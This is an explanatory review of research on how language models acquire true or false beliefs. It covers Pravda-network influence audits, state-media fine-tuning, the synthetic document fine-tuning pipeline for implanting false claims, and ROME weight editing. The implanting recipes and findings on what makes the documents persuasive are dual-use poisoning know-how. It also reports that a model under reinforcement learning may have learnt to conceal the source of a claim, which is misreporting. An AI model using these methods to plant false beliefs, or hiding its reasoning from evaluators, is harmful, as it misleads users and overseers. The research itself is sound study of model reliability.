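When the errors follow a consistent rule, models prefer the more common answer. The smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. (Each problem has only one false solution here, so pair accuracy isn't inflated.) Random errors can outnumber correct solutions without having this effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct one a 20% share, but models with 86 million weights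 gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to new problems, choosing the most probable next character each time. The largest models solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. Some of this gap probably arises because random errors split the probability among many wrong answers. A correct answer with 40% of the probability still comes first if no single error has more than 10%. This can make the model's output more accurate even if the model has no preference for the truth.

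### Errors that a model can predict

When wrong answers follow a consistent rule, a model can predict them as easily as right ones. To test whether this predictability matters, Krestnikov trained larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion weights) on corpora in which the program got multiplications wrong by varying amounts. The corpora differed in how the program chose the amount.

| How the program chose its wrong answer | Share for the correct solution |
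|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers in the problem | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| One false rule for every problem of a type | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4% to 99.0% |

The sum and the last digit each determine the error completely, but the models learnt to use only the last digit. Errors that followed the sum had the same effect as random errors, and the correct solution kept its advantage. When the last digit determined the error, the correct solution's share fell to about seven points below half.

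This doesn't show that the models had adopted the false system. Models with 474 million weights still gave the correct solution 65.1% of the probability when it was compared only with the error that the last digit pointed to. The correct solution's full share was low because these models also gave probability to other errors, possibly because their arithmetic predictions were less certain. The corpora also didn't contain the same problems, so some of the difference may come from how well each model had learnt to multiply.

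In one case, models favored the truth over a consistent error. The program that generated this corpus always got the first multiplication wrong by the same amount and did the rest of the solution correctly. Models with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and smaller models gave it more often. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception, so it isn't yet clear when a model will favor the truth over a consistent error.

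The same contrast is harder to measure in ordinary writing. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made two altered versions. One replaced each name with a random name of the same type. The other replaced names consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", which also preserved which names occur together. Krestnikov trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then compared how they handled the original and altered versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

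With consistent swaps, the models gave the original more probability in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they didn't favour it. (A swap can produce a true sentence, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", but most of the altered text was false.) With random swaps, the figure was about 70%, but this doesn't show whether the models preferred the truth. A typical paragraph contained eight names, each with a great many possible replacements, so a model that copied frequencies would give the original more probability in nearly every pair.

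### Why compression is still only a guess

The paper's title refers to an idea about why models might favour correct answers. A model's total error on a text, measured in bits, equals the length to which the model could compress that text. Correct solutions follow from a few rules, but random errors don't, so a model would have to store each error separately. A consistent false rule takes up about as little space as the true one. If training favours short descriptions, we would expect models to filter out random errors and keep consistent ones, and they roughly did.

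But if compression were the cause, correct solutions should also have a larger advantage over a false system that is longer and more complicated. Krestnikov tested this in two ways.

- **More rules.** With two false rules in place of one, and a random choice between them for each problem, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%. The full share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%.
- **A longer rule.** When a single false rule had to store 64 different numbers in place of one, the share against the error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest models. The full share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

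In both tests, the apparent gain came from models that couldn't predict which error would appear and spread their probability across more answers. An earlier version of the paper used the first result as its main evidence for compression, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn that argument. The last-digit experiment is compatible with compression, but it can't show whether compression is the cause, because an error that depends on one digit is easier to predict and also takes less space to store.

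### From wrong sums to wrong facts

We can ask how contradictory text affects sensitivity for ordinary facts, but not for sums. Suppose a hundred web pages give the height of a village church tower. Forty copy the correct figure from a survey, and sixty are wrong.

| The sixty wrong pages | If the tower is 41 metres tall | If the tower is 43 metres tall |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes its own mistake, spread over twenty heights | 41 on forty pages, any other height on about three | 43 on forty pages, any other height on about three |
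| All copy an old guidebook whose author guessed 38 | 38 on sixty pages, 41 on forty | 38 on sixty pages, 43 on forty |

When the mistakes are scattered, a model that gives the most common height is right in both worlds, even though most of its training text is wrong. The forty pages agree because they depend on the same tower, and they would all change together if its height were different. The model's belief can therefore be sensitive even if training gives it no preference for the truth.

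When the mistakes are all the same, the model answers 38 in both worlds. If the tower really were 38 metres tall, the model would be right, but its belief would be insensitive, because 38 would appear on sixty pages whatever the tower's height.

If fifty pages gave the height as 38 and fifty gave the true height, a model that copied frequencies would give each answer about half the time. It would have no stable disposition to give either answer, so it would believe neither. This is a failure of adherence rather than sensitivity, because the model fails to believe a truth that half the pages contain.

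Mistakes in real text are rarely as scattered as the ones in Krestnikov's program. People copy from each other, and popular misunderstandings lead many writers to the same wrong answer. A careful human reader would consider where the pages got their figures and discount a guidebook that had been wrong about other towers.

### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can produce something like this caution. They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

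1. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some of the training text consisted of questions and answers, for example that xyz was a queen. Separate documents defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers elsewhere in the text, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
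2. They trained the model further on definitions of new aliases. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but this time all of them were correct, and there were no questions and answers to check them against.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better for those with the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model had learnt to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it relied more on those with the reliable tag when it answered questions.

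Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect small but significant. It held up over twenty repetitions with different aliases and tags, and in Pythia models it first became noticeable at a billion parameters. They also varied how often the tags correctly indicated whether a definition was true. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

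The effect is also fragile. On direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?", it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. On these questions, a third tag that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. The model may have learnt to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. All the data were artificial, and nobody knows how strong the effect is in ordinary training, where a source's reliability is much harder to detect than a fixed string at the start of a sentence.

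*Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets the result as an inference. The model behaves as if it had concluded that a source is reliable because this would explain why some of the source's statements fit the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the first stage may leave the weights in a state where learning a reliable definition also improves the related answers, but they don't regard this as a complete explanation.

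More recent work mostly tests how models treat sources in the prompt, rather than what they answer from their weights. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models used a record of past exchanges to adjust how much they trusted other sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted each other and found that the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

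Models can also fail to use a source's reliability when it is given in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt for a four-option question included a predictor's choice and how often the predictor was right. The choice provides no information if the predictor is right 25% of the time, and it must be wrong if the predictor is right 0% of the time. Both models tested shifted towards the predictor's choice in either case.

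Even a model that judged its sources well could only check them against other text. In the fine-tuning experiment, a definition counted as "reliable" if it agreed with the answers, and the model had no other way to check who xyz was. A group that controls enough websites can produce that kind of agreement.

### A network of websites that agree

The Pravda network is a set of pro-Kremlin websites that republish posts from Russian state media, official sites and Telegram channels. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) counts more than 15 million articles, none of them original, on 88 sites in 47 languages. The sites have few human readers, and several research groups suspect that they are meant to influence language models.

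The best-known measurement is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. One false claim was that the Ukrainian president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, which had never been available in Ukraine. When NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots explained the reasons for the ban.

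Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect the following month. They put 13 prompts to four popular chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 8% linked to the network's sites. Most of the answers with links warned that the claims were unverified or disputed.

The difference between 33% and 5% comes largely from the questions and the scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written to elicit misinformation, and another third assumed the false claim was true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. Alyukov and colleagues included three broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and the links to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrower prompts. They argue that the chatbots linked to these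 sites because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a web search returns little except the false story.

Later audits fit this explanation. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the non-profit Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested subjects. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos that tested five models on claims from a different Russian outlet. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported those claims, and 52% refuted them.

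Data voids are particularly bad for sensitivity. In Krestnikov's corpora, every false solution competed with a correct one, but a report of an invented event usually has no competitor, because reporters don't write articles about events that never happened. The Pravda sites reported the invented ban on Truth Social, and they would have reported a real one too, so a chatbot that relies on them will state that the ban happened whether or not it did. Reliable outlets would have covered a real ban, so their lack of coverage is evidence against it, but a chatbot would have to detect that the coverage is missing.

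### From the web into the weights

The chatbots in these audits could generally search the web, so their answers don't show what the models had learnt in training. Researchers have to look at training text for that. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It also reports signs that models had absorbed some of them.

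Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coordinated text more directly in *State media control influences large language models*. They continued training Llama 2, an openly available model with 13 billion weights, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is, but the model trained on scripted articles denied it.

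Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true. A model could become more flattering about a government without changing its answer on any particular fact. But the result shows that a modest amount of coordinated text can change how a model answers, and the newspapers would have carried these scripts even if they were inaccurate.

Developers can try to remove such text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded the Pravda network's domains along with others under EU sanctions. Such filters are part of the training procedure, so they can make a model's beliefs more sensitive if the people choosing the domains know which sites publish without regard to the facts. But blocking domains won't catch all of this text. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, overlapped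 heavily with state-coordinated articles. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site.

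## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on documents from a fictional world?

A few thousand scripted newspaper articles were enough to change how Llama 2 described the Chinese government. Researchers can also target a single claim by having one language model write thousands of invented documents that take it for granted, then fine-tuning another model on them. In one example, the documents are written as if professional bakers baked cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

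This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and several tests of whether the fine-tuned model believes the implanted claim. Six months later, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) added harder tests and compared SDF with two other ways of implanting a claim.

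### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure in Slocum and colleagues' experiments runs as follows.

1. The researchers prepare a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then proposes particular documents of each kind.
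3. The model drafts every document in full, then criticises and revises the draft.
4. The researchers put a short tag at the top of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune a finished chatbot on the mixture by next-word prediction, as in its original training, except that errors on the tag don't count.

The training data for each claim consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. Generating the synthetic documents cost roughly $80 per claim. The chatbot was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) still mostly follows this procedure.

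One of the universe contexts, like the world in which Bonn won, reverses the result of a real vote. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights from the state's constitution. In the universe context, they approve it by 52% to 48%. Rural turnout decides the result, a ban on abortion after six weeks takes effect at once, and other states speed up amendments of their own. Other consequences would have been possible, but the universe context specifies one set so that the documents can agree. For a claim about gravity, it may have to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

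The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim too often. Without them, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The model learns to raise the subject when the tag is present, and it still learns what the documents state.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible they should seem to a model.

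| Class | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance; professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F; New Zealand has a third main island |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane; small children dream only in black and white |
| Events before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment |
| Events after the training cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad failed in December 2024 |

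The two alternative methods were prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before a conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a subject. AlphaEdit handles one short statement at a time, so they first split each universe context into single sentences.

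### Using the claim without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth: how widely a model applies an implanted claim, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents true claims.

To test how widely a model applies the cake claim, they set tasks whose answers should change if cakes bake at 450°F, without mentioning that temperature:

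- Write the software for a smart oven, or a web page with a cake recipe.
- Explain which heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The scores exclude answers that didn't clearly fit either.

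After SDF, models regularly used the implanted claims in such tasks, though they used egregious claims much less often in the practical ones. The implanted claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Prompting worked about as well as SDF on these tasks. Weight editing mostly failed, often changing one detail of the story and leaving the rest unchanged.

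The fine-tuning documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A model that had only learnt which English words go together would be unlikely to do that.

This spread depends on how varied the documents are. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, the documents were just paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but much worse on indirect ones. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of belief, as they were for the models that learnt invented cities from plain statements.

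Training on a false claim can also change beliefs that the claim shouldn't affect. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, the related beliefs of a model with 3 billion weights consistently shifted in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs shifted too. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related beliefs didn't always shift much.

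### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models would stick to an implanted claim when challenged. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The prompted and SDF models responded differently to the warning. When asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model now said that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In most classes, SDF models also maintained their claims in debate, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context. When the researchers pointed out that a claim contradicted another fact, the models tended to reply vaguely that the matter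 needed a nuanced understanding.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens, after which it only repeated itself. In one published transcript, the model reasons about the cake question for nearly 1,000 tokens, mentions that 350°F is common advice, and still settles on 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. When they did, they usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the false claim on more plausible ones.

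Models were less consistent about the inverse-cube law. A model would use it to solve physics problems, then correctly identify it as the mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model with a stable disposition to treat the law as true would have done so in both tasks. Another test showed models the false universe context beside the true one and asked which was more likely. Neither synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) nor prompting was good at getting models to choose the false version of egregious claims.

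To test whether the SDF models were only role-playing, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did so convincingly on ordinary questions. But for subtle claims and events before the cutoff, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did when a wrong answer would have caused real harm. This is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning does more than give the model a role to play.

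SDF models largely dropped their false claims when a simulated web search returned the true universe context. But the original model was about as ready to accept most of those claims when the search returned the false context. Both models may simply defer to authoritative text in the prompt, so the reversal is not clear evidence that the SDF models retained the true facts.

### Looking for the truth inside

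A model might give false answers while internally still representing them as false. Researchers look for this in its activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. They train a probe, a simple formula that uses those numbers to classify statements as true or false.

Slocum and colleagues trained one probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary things and applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. For cakes, the probe would have to classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Claims implanted by either SDF or prompting usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. But prompted models abandon their claims when challenged, so passing this test can't be strong evidence of belief.

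The second probe was better at detecting implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. They included true implants to keep the probe from simply detecting recent fine-tuning. The probe classified most of the false implants as false, but it did so for none of the after-cutoff events and only two of the five before-cutoff events.

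Even a successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The probe was partly detecting a contrast between normal and surprising things, and the synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than web pages do, so it may have been responding to how the documents were written.

*How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that measurement is the main problem in this research, because language models have collections of belief-like tendencies more than clear beliefs that anyone can check. The gravity model fits that description well, but for the Kansas claim, most of the tendencies were consistent with each other.

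### Why some claims take and others don't

The claims about cakes and gravity are in the same class, but the class is only a rough guess at how implausible a claim will seem to the model. The probability that the original model gives to the false option in a multiple-choice question better predicts how well a claim takes hold. On most of the tests, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation among the 24 claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility out of ten predicted much less.

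Less plausible claims also need more text. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions. For egregious claims, scores kept rising with more documents. One such claim was that programmers widely use the comment "ignore below" and that code reviewers obey it. The model gave the false answer to 80% of direct questions after training on 40,000 different documents, but to only 50% when 2,000 documents were repeated for the same amount of training.

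Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size.

To find out what makes the documents persuasive, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that had vague wording, contradictions of the universe context and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the universe context and making them support the claim more directly both helped a lot. Making them look realistic mattered much less.

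Apparent credibility hardly mattered either. The results stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removed all signs of authority. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. In the Pythia experiment, the model could learn from the training text which tag went with correct definitions, whereas SDF gives the model no such record to learn from.

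Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and a third listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but, surprisingly, had little or no effect on their belief in the others. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy.

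One change to the training did prevent the model from adopting the claims, and it worked for every class of claim. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations that each included an instruction to pretend the claim was true, then tested it without the instruction. The model went back to giving true answers. The researchers suspect that this training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

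### Facts or sentences?

SDF pits new text against old, which makes it hard to see how a model learns a fact in the first place. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, avoid the conflict by writing about events that never happened, with invented people and places. The model has nothing to unlearn and can't have met the facts before. The researchers distinguish three things that it might pick up:

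- **Verbatim memorization.** The model reproduces a stretch of training text exactly.
- **Factual memorization.** It can answer questions about facts that it has seen only in documents.
- **Stylistic memorization.** It imitates the form of the documents, but with different content.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the dataset. It began with short premises and expanded each into a fact sheet of names, places and details. It used each sheet to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, then wrote questions about them. The researchers then had GPT-4o answer every question without seeing the document. They based their multiple-choice tests only on the questions it couldn't answer, because a model could guess the answers to the others without having learned them from the documents.

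They also held text back from training in different ways. When they held back one blog post about an event, the model had still read about that event elsewhere. When they held back every news article, it had read the facts in other documents but had never seen the style of a news article. When they held back every document about one third of the events, it could learn only the style of such documents from the rest. If a model gets better at predicting documents about events it has never read about, it must be learning how such documents are written.

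Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on text that was 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web pages. They also tried 50% and 100% fiction, but the models then seemed only to memorise the wording. (Slocum and colleagues also use a mixture that is half synthetic, but they train on 40,000 different documents once each, while this experiment repeats a smaller set many times.) At 5%, the models became better at answering questions about the fictional events, so they had learnt more than the wording. The conditions that favour memorising wording seemed to differ from those that favour learning facts.

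Training on the fact sheets improved the answers least, even though the sheets state everything briefly and plainly. Varied documents worked better, as they did for the cake claim. But some results suggest that the models relied on general patterns in the fictional text instead of particular facts. For example, a model could learn what sort of names GPT-4o tends to invent and choose the option that sounds right. It would score better on the questions without having learned what happened at any of the events.

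### Believing whatever is in the prompt

Each new claim normally needs its own round of SDF. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, including claims it had never trained on.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about many false claims. Each document followed a prompt that stated its claim. The documents varied in type, tone and length, and in whether they stated the claim outright, assumed it, mentioned it in passing or elaborated on it. A final edit removed every allusion to the truth. They also added documents about true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the marked part as a sign of falsehood.

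Sutradhar and Roger then put new false claims in the prompt. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believed this should give a high altitude when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital. They define the belief rate as the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. A response that begins "according to the provided facts" doesn't count.

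On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 claims on, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. All the claims came from the same generator, which may have made the new ones easier to accept. The rate was lower for claims from two public datasets, at about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion weights, acted on about 90% of the claims, but it usually cited the prompt when it did, and its belief rate never rose above 0.2.

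The beliefs were also less resistant to challenge than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, a user asked the model to reconsider and then insisted that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The trained model kept the false claim to the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single claim by ordinary SDF kept theirs more often.

To stop the model from citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the claim without ever mentioning where the claim came from. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the measure. The researchers warn that the model may have learnt to keep quiet about the prompt without believing the claim any more than before, which makes its scores harder to trust. The problem was severe in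 an early attempt, where the model wrote out almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

They therefore also looked for signs of doubt in the activations. Their tool translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and they counted how many of the top ten words at each position were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". When the original model had just processed a false claim in the marked part of the prompt, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. For the model trained on many claims, the counts were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so it seemed to treat them alike.

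However, training also reduced the signs of doubt about false statements outside the marked part, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 on a separate set of statements. The trained models were apparently less likely to register falsehood even in statements they had not been trained to accept.

### Invented minerals and real ones

Ordinary SDF can also change beliefs that have nothing to do with the claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability of "real". Some of the things were real, such as the mineral olivine and the Irrawaddy River. Others were inventions that no model could have read about, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". The measure of how well a model tells them apart is

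separation = average P("real") for real things − average P("real") for invented things

A perfect score is 1, and a model that can't tell the difference scores 0.

| Model | P("real") for real things | P("real") for invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| After training on many claims given in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

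Each of the 25 SDF models was trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim. None of those documents should have affected the models' judgement of whether orrenite exists, but the models became much more likely to accept that it does. They remained just as confident about real things and were still good at recognising well-known fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925. The training therefore mainly made them less likely to doubt unfamiliar names. Thousands of confidently written documents full of invented researchers and institutes may teach a model that unfamiliar names usually refer to real things.

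The fine-tuning also leaves traces that have little to do with truth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from those biases. Slocum and colleagues found such traces after SDF even while the model processed unrelated web pages, at least when they left out the tag and the extra web text.

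These side effects make SDF a less exact test of sensitivity, because the fine-tuning changes more than the fact in question. A model trained on an ordinary corpus in a world where bakers used 450°F would have no particular reason to believe in orrenite or to keep bringing up cakes.

### Dependence and gullibility

A model's belief that cakes bake at 350°F is sensitive only if it depends on what people write about baking. The SDF results are good evidence that it does. Changing the text changes the model's answer, along with the oven software it writes and the maintenance budgets it draws up. The test is harder than it needs to be in one way, because the new documents had to outweigh all the recipes giving 350°F that the model had already learnt from.

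But the new documents also had advantages over ordinary writing about cakes. They came at the end of training, agreed with one another, and repeated the temperature many times, whereas a real recipe gives it once. A model that switches its answer after SDF might not do so after training on a more natural corpus.

The same results show that false text is enough to produce a belief. No baker changed the temperature of an oven, and the models came to answer "450°F" anyway. How much this harms adherence depends on how often such text exists when the original claim is true:

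P(believes p | p true) ≤ 1 − P(false documents | p true) × P(gives up p | false documents)

Suppose a model gives up a true claim 90% of the time when it trains on enough false documents. If enough false documents exist for one true claim in a hundred, the probability that the model believes a true claim can still be as high as 0.991. If they exist for one in five, as they might for subjects that attract propaganda, the probability is at most 0.82.

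The experiment with labels makes the problem look worse. The models learnt the false result of the Kansas vote even from articles labelled as false, although they could recognise the warning when asked about it. A careful person would have learnt nothing about the vote from such articles. For plausible claims, then, the models' answers depend on what the documents state and very little on whether there is reason to trust those documents. If such answers track the truth, it is mostly because the writers were honest and the developers chose their sources well.

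Implausible claims are a partial exception. A model's earlier training makes it harder to instil the belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, and the warning labels did have some effect on such claims. This resistance helps adherence by protecting well-supported beliefs from a modest amount of false text.

It also doesn't show that those beliefs are insensitive. If New Zealand had a third main island, there would be maps of it, ferry timetables and rugby results, and no atlas would leave it out. SDF adds 40,000 documents about the island but removes none of the contrary evidence the model has already learnt. A model that rejects the island after SDF might well accept it after training on text from a world where people lived there. No such comparison is available for a law of nature such as gravity.

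However, claims that a model rates as improbable are harder to train into it even when they are true. For example, Assad's government fell in December 2024. Slocum and colleagues chose events like this because they were in the news, and the false versions, in which the events didn't happen, tended to be more plausible to a model whose training text ended earlier. Before any fine-tuning, Llama often gave answers that fitted the false versions. In such cases, a model that gives less weight to improbable reports will learn the truth more slowly than the falsehood.

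## What happens when a fact is changed directly in the weights?

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one false claim also made models more likely to accept invented minerals as real. Weight editing is meant to be more precise. A researcher finds the weights that produce one answer, calculates a change to them, and applies it in a single step, without any documents. In the Bundestag example, the edited model would complete "The Bundestag sits in" with "Bonn", and ideally its unrelated answers would not change.

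### Finding the right layer

Most methods for changing a fact directly in a model's weights first locate the fact and then edit it. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) as a tool for studying how models store facts.

The models Meng and colleagues studied consist of a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token it has read, and the layer adds two contributions to that list. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. To find out which contributions matter for recalling a fact, they ran a model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle".

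1. In the clean run, they recorded all the model's internal numbers.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the noise again but put back one recorded list of numbers, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that list is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6.

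Meng and colleagues then tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, and they carried over best to other wordings of the question at the 18th layer. This is roughly the same location that the earlier experiment identified.

### Keys and values

An MLP contains two matrices. The first produces a vector k, which Meng and colleagues call a key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk. On their account, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value carries the facts the model has stored about it. ROME changes W in three steps.

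1. It finds the subject's key, k*, by averaging the keys that the model computes when the subject's name follows various short random texts.
2. It searches for a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It alters W so that k* now produces v*.

The altered matrix is

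W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C summarises the keys that the model computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. The edited matrix changes the outputs for ordinary keys less, measured by squared error, than any other matrix that turns k* into v*. The method is called "rank-one" because the change to the matrix is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

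W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk ÷ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

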